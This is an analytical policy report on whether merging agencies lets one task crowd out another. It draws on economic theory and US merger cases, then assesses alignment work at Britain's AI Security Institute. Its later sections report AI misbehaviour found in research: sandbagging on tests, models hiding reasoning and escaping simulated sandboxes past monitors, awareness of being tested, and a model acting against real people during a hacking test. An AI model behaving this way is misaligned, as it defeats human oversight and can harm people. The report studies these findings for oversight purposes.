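A joint body would probably handle a discovery like this better than two separate ones, because the people who test models and the people who organise repairs need the same facts quickly. The main danger would be conflicting incentives. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, so it could have a use for an unrepaired weakness. There is no sign that it delayed the warning in this case. Still, it would be useful for a body with no intelligence role to have access to the findings and decide when the methods no longer need to stay secret. The companies' own deadline of mid-2027 would be a reasonable time for a first review.

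## When agencies are merged, does one task displace the other?

One task sometimes displaces another after a merger, but the merger is rarely the only cause. The US Coast Guard shifted boats and aircraft from its traditional work to port security soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about 18 months before it joined the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Economic theory predicts that people will neglect the task whose results are harder to measure. The evidence from merged agencies only partly supports this, because a recent attack seems to influence priorities more than ease of measurement does.

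### A worker with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the best-known model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties, and began with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents thought they would give up whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

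In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between task 1 and task 2, and the employer can measure only task 1. The measure, *x*, equals the effort spent on task 1 plus some random error. The employer pays a fixed salary, *β*, and a bonus at the rate *α*:

> pay = *β* + *α* × *x*

How tiring the work is depends only on the worker's total effort. An extra hour is therefore equally tiring on either task, but it earns *α* on task 1 and nothing on task 2. If *α* is above zero, the worker will spend no time on task 2. If *α* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

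Suppose an analyst at an AI institute works on both security and alignment. Managers can count the security flaws the analyst finds, but they have no good measure of progress on alignment. The value of each task to the institute is the square root of the days spent on it, so the first few days add the most. The analyst will willingly work 50 days a quarter for a fixed salary. Each day beyond that is more tiresome than the last, so the analyst would need at least $10 to make up for the first extra day, $20 for the second, and so on.

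The institute now offers a $145 bonus for each day's worth of security results. The analyst works 14 extra days, because the fourteenth costs $140 and a fifteenth would cost $150.

| | Days on security | Days on alignment | Value to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 25 | 25 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Bonus for security | 64 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The institute gets 28 percent more work but 20 percent less value. With a bonus of one dollar, the total value would be even lower, about 7, because the analyst would still abandon alignment but would work no extra days.

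Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for the case in which the rest of the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, even if a bonus would make the worker try much harder and the worker does not mind taking risks.

The result depends on several assumptions. The two tasks must compete for the same time, and the worker must not care which gets done. Many alignment researchers do care, so a small bonus might not change what they work on. The tasks also must not help each other. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase effort on both. Security work helped with alignment, for example, when the British hacking test uncovered an alignment failure in Claude Mythos 5.

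Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They found that only one worker should be responsible for each task, and that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest. The employer can then offer a bonus for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the other tasks.

This argument supports separate jobs, which can exist within a single organisation. It does not divide the work neatly into safety and security. An AI institute could measure how often a model misbehaves in a standard alignment test about as easily as it could count software flaws. Open-ended research into how a model might deceive its overseers, or into what a foreign intelligence service might try next, is harder to measure. On this reasoning, the two easier-to-measure tasks belong in one job and the two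 research problems in the other. An institute might still prefer to group the tasks by expertise, which the economic model leaves out because it treats the two workers as identical.

### From workers to agencies

Government agencies seldom pay bonuses for results, but Congress can reward or punish a whole agency by changing its budget, widening its powers or calling its head to an unpleasant hearing. The legal scholar Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, used the two-task model to predict that a US federal agency will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. According to Biber, this can happen even if the agency shares all of Congress's goals, because it still has to show Congress results.

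Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife on the same land. It was slow to broaden its focus beyond timber after Congress told it to give weight to other uses, and slow to collect information about how well it was protecting wildlife. Biber attributes this partly to the difficulty of measurement, but also to the professional outlook of the agency's staff and how strongly it shaped new recruits.

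Biber also takes seriously the possibility that Congress may have wanted the timber. Congress kept asking for higher timber sales when it set the Forest Service's budget, so the agency was arguably following its real instructions. The same explanation could apply to any merger. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006), a study of the creation of DHS, argues that earlier reorganisations also seem to reflect presidents' efforts to gain more control over agencies, including over work unrelated to the stated purpose. If a government merges two bodies because it wants less of one task, the resulting decline in that task is a policy choice, and keeping the bodies apart might not have prevented it.

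Broader research on agencies with several tasks is divided on whether to separate those tasks. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, probably because they more often had to support and restrain the same people or companies at once. The comparison does not prove that adding a programme makes an agency perform worse, since agencies with many programmes may also have harder jobs. According to the study, separating conflicting tasks inside an agency can also lead to poor coordination, and ranking them can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked ones.

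The US Atomic Energy Commission had a well-known conflict between its tasks, because it both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that this made it a poor safety regulator, and in 1974 Congress gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A body that oversees both AI safety and AI security has a milder conflict, because both tasks involve restraining the same companies. Its conflict would be more like the Atomic Energy Commission's if it also had to promote the AI industry.

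*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that combining competing tasks can still be better than separating them if the work needs coordination. Research on companies gives this some support. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* describes how a firm pursuing both efficiency and quality may find changes that improve both. It also reports that firms cope better with several goals if their staff often coordinate face to face.

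### The Coast Guard after 2001

The Coast Guard is the best-documented case because it records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each kind of work. Besides protecting ports, it rescues sailors, enforces fishing laws, maintains navigation aids, inspects ships and deals with oil spills. It became part of DHS in March 2003.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Coast Guard's hours before the 2001 attacks with those in fiscal year 2003, which ended that September. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) found that total hours had risen by 39 percent. The budget had grown by 32 percent after inflation and the number of staff by 9 percent. Yet hours fell for every programme outside homeland security except icebreaking and related work.

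| Programme | Change in hours | Results in fiscal 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | More than twelvefold | No comparable measure |
| Stopping illegal migration by sea | Up 81 percent | Stable, but just below target |
| Search and rescue | Down 22 percent | Stable, with over 87 percent of sailors in distress saved |
| Domestic fisheries enforcement | Down 26 percent | Stable, with about 97 percent of fishermen obeying the rules |

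The Coast Guard therefore displaced some of its older work even though its budget was growing quickly. But of the eight programmes with performance data, four had stable results, three had improved and one had figures still pending. Officials attributed these results to new technology, better intelligence and cooperation with other agencies, but GAO found that they had little data to support this.

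The measures could also have missed some of the harm. The fisheries figure is the share of fishermen the Coast Guard found to be following the rules, so it might not change if fewer patrols let more offenders go unnoticed. The rescue figure is more reassuring because deaths at sea are harder to overlook, and there was no obvious rise in deaths when hours fell by a fifth.

These results only partly fit the two-task model. Port security grew most, but GAO had no performance data with which to assess it. The Coast Guard later assessed the programme by estimating how much it had reduced the risk of maritime terrorism, then replaced that estimate with four new measures in 2011. By contrast, it could count the sailors it rescued, yet it spent fewer hours on rescue. The model might still apply if Congress was rewarding visible activity, such as patrols, instead of results. A simpler explanation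 is that the country had just suffered a terrorist attack and wanted protection from another.

### Did joining Homeland Security make it worse?

The Coast Guard's shift toward security began before the merger. GAO reported that the Coast Guard had to shift its priorities "suddenly and dramatically" after the attacks, when it was still outside the new department. Maritime Professional's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009) noted that fiscal 2008 was the seventh straight year in which security took more hours than all other work. The first of those years began in October 2001, so the merger could not have started the pattern, although it might have prolonged it.

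In *Running Aground*, the legal scholar Cuéllar (2007) argued that security work displaced other tasks after agencies were merged into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Political appointees there knew that the public would judge them mainly on preventing terrorism, and the new secretary had the power to move resources between tasks. Cuéllar's strongest evidence is that the Coast Guard's spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million a year in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005, and that the share of DHS resources for work outside homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. The total DHS budget hardly changed over that period apart from emergency funds, so the smaller share meant less money for that work.

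Cuéllar also cites early figures showing that hours had fallen by 43 percent for marine safety and 64 percent for environmental protection. These are weaker evidence because they count only hours of ship, boat and aircraft use, and the Coast Guard does most of this work without them, as when an inspector boards a tanker in port. The fall in environmental spending avoids that problem, but it covers 2001 to 2005, which includes time before the merger. It suggests displacement but doesn't separate the effect of the merger from that of the attacks.

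Congress had tried to prevent this. The law that created DHS prohibited the secretary from substantially reducing any of the Coast Guard's tasks and required the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to review them every year. The prohibition was in force for part of the period in which environmental spending fell, so its protection was incomplete, but the annual reviews made it possible to track later changes.

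By fiscal 2011 the older tasks had recovered as a group. According to DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012), they took 328,008 hours, about 10 percent more than before the attacks. Security tasks took 355,586 hours, 91 percent more than before the attacks. Each group received about half the budget. Marine safety hours had risen by 40 percent in three years, from 45,794 to 64,210.

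The older tasks were getting more hours than before the attacks, but their share of all hours was still lower, at 48 percent compared with 62 percent. The total hours could also hide a loss in one task, and the inspector general did not check the accuracy of the Coast Guard's figures. It is also impossible to tell how much of the recovery came from the law rather than from new boats and the passage of time.

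### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps the United States prepare for and recover from disasters. It was an independent agency until March 2003, when it and the Coast Guard joined DHS. After Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, many people blamed the poor response on DHS's focus on terrorism.

Spending had moved in that direction. GAO's *Homeland Security* (February 2005) reports that a grant programme to help local emergency services prepare for terrorism grew from about $91 million in fiscal 2001 to about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2003. A second GAO report, *Homeland Security* (July 2005), finished weeks before the hurricane, found that 12 of the 15 emergency scenarios the government was using for planning were terrorist attacks. State officials and emergency workers told GAO that the grants focused too heavily on terrorism.

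But much of the money could serve both purposes. DHS had used the 15 emergencies to draw up a list of 36 things that emergency services should be able to do, and GAO judged that 30 of them, such as search and rescue, were also useful for accidents and natural disasters. Most of the differences concerned prevention, which is sometimes possible for terrorist attacks but not for hurricanes. By 2005 DHS was also encouraging local services to buy equipment suitable for either kind of emergency. GAO could not determine how much the grants had improved local services' work because there were no common standards for their performance.

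FEMA's own finances show both gains and losses. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) calculated that between fiscal 2003 and 2005, FEMA gained programmes worth over $1.3 billion and lost others worth nearly $1.5 billion. Its staff numbers stayed about the same. Its regular funding outside the disaster relief fund rose from $840 million in 2001 to $1,047 million in 2005, though some of this was grant money that FEMA passed on to others.

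After the merger, FEMA had to contribute to the new department's start-up and running costs, and in 2005 DHS may have charged it more than its fair share compared with several larger agencies. GAO could not determine the full effect on FEMA's daily work because FEMA did not keep adequate records of the staff and money it used for that work. An AI body that wanted to know whether a merger had harmed alignment research would face the same problem if it had not recorded who was working on what before the merger.

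The merger also split FEMA's own work. Over about two years, DHS moved FEMA's preparedness functions elsewhere in the department and left FEMA with disaster response. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) reported that many emergency managers had feared this would harm FEMA and the public. After Katrina, Congress returned many of the functions to FEMA and protected it from similar transfers. So the harm may have come partly from separating two tasks that belonged together, which would support a carefully designed joint body.

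Poor management is another explanation for FEMA's problems after the merger. GAO found that FEMA had no strategic workforce plan and no plan for keeping its ordinary programmes running when staff left to deal with a disaster. These failings made the problems of the merger worse, but a merger does not prevent an agency from writing such plans. Government Executive's *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks* (2009) reports that the DHS inspector general, Richard Skinner, considered leadership more important than structure. Skinner also warned that removing FEMA from DHS would cause "considerable upheaval". He was judging from within the department, but FEMA's record supports his concern about upheaval, since the agency had been through several reorganisations in the two years before it joined DHS.

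There is good evidence that, before Hurricane Katrina, preparing for terrorism took priority over preparing for natural disasters. There is much less evidence that the merger caused this, or that an independent FEMA would have handled the hurricane well. Congress and the president had told DHS to give terrorism special emphasis, and they could have given separate agencies the same instruction.

### Two nuclear mergers

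The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, combined much of its headquarters oversight of safety and security in 2006. It merged its Office of Environment, Safety and Health with its Office of Security and Safety Performance Assurance to form the Office of Health, Safety and Security. The second of the merged offices had already dealt with both subjects.

In July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at the department's Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stored highly enriched uranium. The break-in was a serious security failure under a joint oversight office, but guards, contractors and local managers were responsible for protecting the site from day to day, so it is not evidence that safety work had displaced security work. Showing displacement would require comparing the number of inspectors and inspections in each field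 before and after 2006.

When the department broke up the joint office in 2014, it divided the work by function instead of restoring separate safety and security offices. One new office took on policy and assistance, another took on independent assessments, and both covered safety and security. The department evidently saw more need to separate advisers from assessors than to separate safety from security.

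In Britain, an established nuclear safety regulator took on security in 2007, when the Office for Civil Nuclear Security joined the nuclear directorate of the Health and Safety Executive. The directorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2011. The regulator itself says the security side then gained standing by copying the safety side's principles and qualifications.

This is the clearest of the four cases in which one discipline learned from the other. But the account covers qualifications and rules, not staff numbers or spending, so it does not show whether either task lost resources.

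### What made displacement likelier?

One task seems most likely to displace another after a recent attack, which is the condition with the best support. The Coast Guard's port security hours multiplied after September 2001, while the agency was still outside DHS, and grants for terrorism preparedness rose about thirtyfold in two years. The British and American nuclear mergers of 2006 and 2007 did not follow an attack on a nuclear site, and neither shows a comparable sign of a rapid shift. Two cases on each side are too few for a firm conclusion, but the Coast Guard's shift came before it joined DHS, which is hard to explain without the attack.

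Competition for the same limited resource matters more than unequal budgets. The Coast Guard had much more money in 2003 than in 2001, but a boat guarding a harbour could not also patrol a fishing ground. Once the Coast Guard had more boats, it could restore time to its older tasks without cutting the hours spent on security. In an AI institute, the limited resource might be the few engineers who can test the most capable models, or the computing power those tests need. A larger total budget would not protect alignment research if security staff had first claim on both.

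A task is more likely to be displaced when its results are hard to measure, but this doesn't always happen. At the Coast Guard, environmental protection lost funding, and its hours at sea measured little of the work. But port security was also hard to measure, and it grew more than any other task. Poor measurement seems most dangerous for a task without strong political support, because nobody outside the agency is likely to notice its decline. Alignment research could easily be in that position in a year when hackers are causing visible damage.

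The evidence is weakest on the effect of drawing leaders from one side. Cuéllar's account of appointees who expected the public to judge them on terrorism is plausible, and in the Forest Service a dominant profession shaped the agency's priorities for decades. Yet the British regulator began as a safety body and still raised the status of security. Its managers' backgrounds may have mattered less than what they chose to reward.

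If the same engineers at an AI institute tested models for both hacking skills and misalignment, security work would be most likely to displace alignment work just after a serious cyberattack. The institute could prepare by recording how much time they spend on each before any attack. Moving them to urgent security work after an attack might be the right decision, but the institute would know how much alignment work it had postponed and could set a date for returning to it.

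## Did alignment work shrink when Britain's institute was renamed?

Alignment work did not visibly shrink in the year after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2025 the institute launched a grant programme for alignment research, and the programme had doubled in size by mid-2026. Around that time, however, the institute's chief scientist and several members of its alignment team left for a new nonprofit, and there appear to be no public figures for how many alignment researchers remain.

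The government narrowed the institute's remit by ruling out work on bias and free speech, but it kept work on the risk that people could lose control of AI. Neither the new name nor the narrower remit proves that alignment work fell. Whether it did is harder to establish, because the institute's public information covers grants and publications much better than staff.

### What the minister changed

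Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were all cases of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

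Kyle also wrote in the letter that he had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly available.

The defence partnerships changed less. Kyle said the institute would continue its work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The two were already assessing whether advanced models had scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and on a laboratory for AI security research.

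Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure organisations adopt AI responsibly.

He gave no budget or staff numbers for the criminal misuse team and did not say whether its members would come from existing teams. Transferring researchers to the team could reduce alignment work, but hiring new staff with new money need not, so the announcement alone is not enough to tell whether security work displaced anything.

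### How far did the remit narrow?

The government maintained that the institute's priorities had not changed. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the minister described them as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". If so, ruling out work on bias only confirmed what the institute was already doing. But it would still have been harder for the institute's leaders to start a large project on bias later, after a minister had told Parliament that the subject belonged elsewhere.

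The institute's remit also grew, since it gained a team for crime. Its research has remained broader than Kyle's examples suggest. In June 2026 its Human Influence team published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, covering five languages in both text and speech. AISI has also published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion matters to fraud, but neither project is mainly about weapons or hacking.

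Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. In both documents, Kyle cited a warning from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the country must not ignore such risks, and told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He used "security" broadly enough to cover a danger that involves no human attacker.

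That passage is good evidence that the government kept loss of control in the institute's work, but much weaker evidence that the institute would give the subject much attention. Kyle did not mention alignment by name, and he attached no money, staff or deadline to it, but he did announce a team and a partner ministry for crime.

### What critics feared

Axios had reported doubt about which safety work might lose priority. The minister soon settled the question for bias by saying that the institute would not focus on it. Objections to excluding bias do not depend on whether alignment work later grew or shrank.

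The prediction about alignment needs figures from before and after February 2025. The public record has gaps on both sides of that date.

| Measure | Before the renaming | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through the Alignment Project | None, as it did not yet exist | £30 million in total |
| Researchers on the alignment team | No public figure | No public figure |
| Spending on alignment within the institute | No public figure | No public figure |
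| Vacancies | No comparable list | Two of eight openings in October 2026 concerned alignment |
| Publications by subject | No published totals | No published totals, but several reports on loss of control |

Even a complete table would not isolate the effect of the new name. Governments and companies became much more interested in AI over the same period, so both security and alignment work might have grown under any name. The American institute would be a poor comparison because it also changed its name later in 2025.

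### Did alignment grants grow?

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. Amazon agreed to provide free cloud computing credits. Kyle, who had renamed the institute five months earlier, backed the project as a way to protect the public from the most serious risks of AI.

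Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to AISI, recipients could also get computing resources and regular help from a researcher on its alignment team. By mid-2026 the project had grown to £30 million, according to Resolution, the nonprofit that the departing researchers helped to found. Its founders include people from the team that ran the project, so they were well placed to know the total.

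This is the best evidence against crowding out, because the institute was expanding its support for alignment just when critics expected that work to lose priority. But the money comes from a coalition, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from the British government. A company or charity could have paid for most of it while the institute's own spending on alignment stayed the same.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the project also funds control and interpretability, which are not alignment in the strict sense. Control means restricting and monitoring a model so that it can do little harm even if it is misaligned. Interpretability means studying how a model works internally. Both are useful for safety, but a rise in total funding could hide a fall in work on making models pursue the right goals.

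Finally, most of the grant money pays for research outside the institute. A government body can fund more outside research while its own team shrinks, but that research cannot fully replace the team. Officials who receive an urgent warning from a company need someone they can ask that afternoon, and a university team on a two-year grant cannot easily fill that role. The project also relies on the institute's alignment researchers to help grant recipients, so losing those researchers could make the same £30 million less useful.

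Political interest might explain the growth better than the renaming does. Transformer noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. If alignment was becoming more popular with governments generally, the British grants might have grown even faster without the renaming. We can't test this with the available figures, but the grants do rule out a general collapse in support.

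### What has the institute published?

The institute has published a series of studies on how people might detect or oversee a misaligned model. In December 2025 it reported on ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The study was a game in which testers looked for models that were hiding their abilities.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assesses how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate them after an incident. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. The institute expected the foundations of this oversight to weaken unless someone intervened.

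The institute then looked for signs of this in its tests of unreleased models and published the results on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the first model's actions and written reasoning as it works. The researchers found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

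An accompanying post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes several of these trends. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (restricted test environments). When a monitor could see only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

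These publications make it hard to argue that the institute stopped working on loss of control to concentrate on criminals and hackers. AISI calls monitorability a priority research area. The team also seems to have been somewhat stable, since four of the five people who wrote the May report also worked on the December one, which has eight authors.

This evidence is less conclusive about alignment itself, because monitoring can catch a misaligned model without correcting it. The institute makes a similar distinction when it writes that oversight is more important because alignment is unsolved. An institute could publish excellent work on catching misaligned models while doing less and less research on aligning them, and anyone who counted both as "alignment" would miss the change.

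Counting publications by subject would help only a little. The institute labels its posts, but the labels do not separate safety from security. Two of five posts from May and June 2026 are labelled "Organisation" and concern agreements with Germany and Australia. The other three are labelled "Engineering", "Human Influence" and "Model Transparency", and the "Model Transparency" post announces *Loss of Oversight*. A short announcement would also count the same as a year's research. Research hours or spending by subject would be a much better measure.

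### Who is left on the alignment team?

In October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, but it did not break that number down by team. It listed alignment among its research areas, along with safeguards and control. The only recent public evidence of hiring is its list of vacancies, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, which had eight entries that month.

Only four of the eight entries were for specific jobs, and two of those were in alignment. One, which the institute listed under "Alignment", was for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. The other was for a researcher or engineer on an "Alignment Red Team". The remaining two jobs were for a software engineer on chemical and biological risks and an engineering lead on human influence. The other four entries were general invitations to express interest, including one for people who want to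 work on controlling AI agents and investigating what they have done.

Half of the specific jobs is a high share, but the sample is tiny and comes from a single month. The advertisements could mean that the team was growing, or that the institute was replacing people who had left that summer. Either way, they show that the institute still wanted an alignment team and was prepared to pay for one.

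The wording of the two job listings suggests that the kind of alignment work may be changing, though two vacancies are too few to establish a trend. Both jobs are fairly practical, while several of the researchers who left were interested in theory, such as finding training methods with a mathematical guarantee. An alignment team can stay the same size and still stop doing its most speculative work, which may be the work that nobody else in government would do.

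### Why did the chief scientist leave?

Geoffrey Irving, previously a researcher at Google DeepMind, became a research director at the institute in April 2024 and later its chief scientist. He announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, giving family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start an alignment research nonprofit and to keep advising the institute.

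In June 2026 Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026) the launch of the nonprofit Resolution, then called Sequent. Its founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies the theory of how neural networks learn. Besides Irving, two founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute, and more of its alignment researchers joined them. By August Irving was introducing himself as Resolution's chief scientist, as gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a conference debate shows.

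Irving's account does not support reading this as a protest against the institute's focus on security. He called the institute his favourite job so far and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his position. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because success tends to bring a team more freedom.

His praise is not conclusive, because he was leaving on good terms and hoped to stay on as an adviser, which gave him reasons to be polite. He also mentioned a period when the opportunities for useful government action seemed to have shrunk, before they recently expanded "enormously", but he did not connect that period to the renaming. Still, if security work had been pushing alignment aside, he could have left out the remark about friction instead of claiming the opposite.

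Irving moved for family reasons, but that doesn't explain why his colleagues joined him. Resolution gives several reasons for starting a large new organisation. The founders thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within a few years, and they doubted that alignment would be ready in time. They wanted to pursue many approaches at once and have the researchers working on them talk regularly. They also wanted to automate much of the research with AI, which takes a lot of computing power and security good enough for companies to share their most capable models.

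The founders compared their plan with joining an AI company, not with staying in government. They preferred to be outside the companies because they might need to warn the public loudly if alignment turned out to be very hard. They also feared being drawn into the same few research approaches, and wrote that in a company it can be difficult to escape "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

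That last worry is about short-term safety work displacing long-term safety work at companies. The founders expected the same pressure inside Resolution. It may well exist in a government institute too, where ministers want answers about the latest model, but the founders did not accuse the institute of this. Except for Irving's, their reasons for leaving the institute are not public.

Money is another possible explanation, unrelated to security. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The founders had already launched the organisation with a plan to raise $100 million to $150 million, so the grant did not prompt the decision, but the prospect of such funding may have.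 Resolution also pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities.

### What did the departures cost?

The institute lost several researchers and its chief scientist, which reduced its capacity for alignment work unless it replaced them quickly. Alignment work would then have shrunk even if the departures had nothing to do with security. The size of the drop is unknown because it depends on the size of the team, and losing four people would hurt a team of eight far more than a team of 40.

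Irving's own departure may have taken less time away from alignment research than it appears. By his account, he was spending only about 20 percent of his time on alignment by the end, and the other 80 percent advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks. The greater loss may have been influence, because someone who works across teams and reports directly to senior officials can raise a neglected subject in meetings that a specialist would not attend.

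Alignment research as a whole may have gained from the move. Resolution's grant is worth around £120 million, or four times the size of the Alignment Project, at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026 when it converted about £600 million of British AI funding to roughly $800 million. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch, and it will publish its work openly unless a review finds that the work could be misused. It also has a small budget to fund researchers elsewhere.

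More research outside government does not fully make up for less inside it. Resolution can study how to align a model, but it has no public authority, and its founders do not expect companies to share their most capable models with outsiders without strong security. The institute tests models before their release, and if it has fewer people who understand alignment, it may run those tests competently and still misread the results. Irving's advisory role could reduce this problem, depending on how much time he gives the role.

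### Where did the new money go?

On 24 October 2026 the government announced a set of AI investments. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual allocations and found a total of £621 million, two-thirds of which went to four security programmes.

| Programme | Allocation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new laboratory, tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures |
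| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cybersecurity |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cybersecurity, including £25 million for British innovators |

None of these allocations is specifically for alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic together also promised up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical support, all for the biosecurity laboratory. If the government considered alignment its most urgent problem, it would probably have given alignment a separate allocation.

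But this is evidence about priorities for new money, not about cuts. The £415 million includes all of the institute's £120 million, so any alignment work the institute funds from that allocation is counted as "security". The remaining £295 million went to three programmes at other bodies, so it could not have directly crowded out alignment work at the institute. It might do so indirectly if those bodies hire the same people, although a pathogen specialist is unlikely to have been an alignment researcher.

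The announcement does not break down the £120 million, so the institute could be spending 5 percent of it on alignment (£6 million) or 25 percent (£30 million, as much as the entire Alignment Project). It is also unclear how many years the money covers, which makes it hard to compare with earlier budgets.

### The institute in late 2026

Security work is more likely to displace alignment work in Britain now than it was in February 2025, because displacement is most likely after a recent attack. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also saw evidence of AI assistance in an attack that had forced services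 at the work and pensions ministry offline a week earlier.

The institute had already shifted staff to security that autumn, but in response to an alignment failure. In August it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during one of the institute's hacking tests, and it then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened the limits on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing.

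It is unclear whether alignment researchers were among the staff who did this work. If they were, their own research may have slowed for a few weeks, which seems reasonable if it helped prevent a repeat. The example also shows how hard it would be to divide the institute's hours into safety and security, since the work restricted what models could do after they had misbehaved.

The institute's leaders have made loss of control their main message to the government. On 29 November its two directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to the committee, and the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were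 "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter is striking because the government had renamed the directors' institute to emphasise weapons, hacking and crime. The directors could have written about cyberattacks, which were rising sharply that month, but the passages that Burnham chose to read were about control. This suggests that the new name has not stopped the institute from raising control at the highest level. However, the warning doesn't show that the institute has a research programme on control, and the directors might be worried partly because too few of its staff work on the problem.

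Burnham responded with four principles for international talks on AI. The first was that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Another was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) made human control of AI the government's central message. If other countries agree to independent checks, Britain will need more people who can judge whether a model is misaligned, and it will compete for them with Resolution and the AI companies.

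Other signs from the autumn are mixed. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This ties the institute's leadership more closely to security policy, but November's letter is a reason not to assume that this excludes loss of control. In October the journalist Ros Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose. The concern was that a research body without a regulator's role is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow, which differs from the criticism made in 2025.

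The institute could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing the size and budget of its alignment team just before the renaming, just before the departures to Resolution, and now. A fall between the first two dates while security teams grew would support the critics. A fall only after the second date would suggest that the departures were the cause, and the next question would be how quickly the institute had replaced the people it lost.

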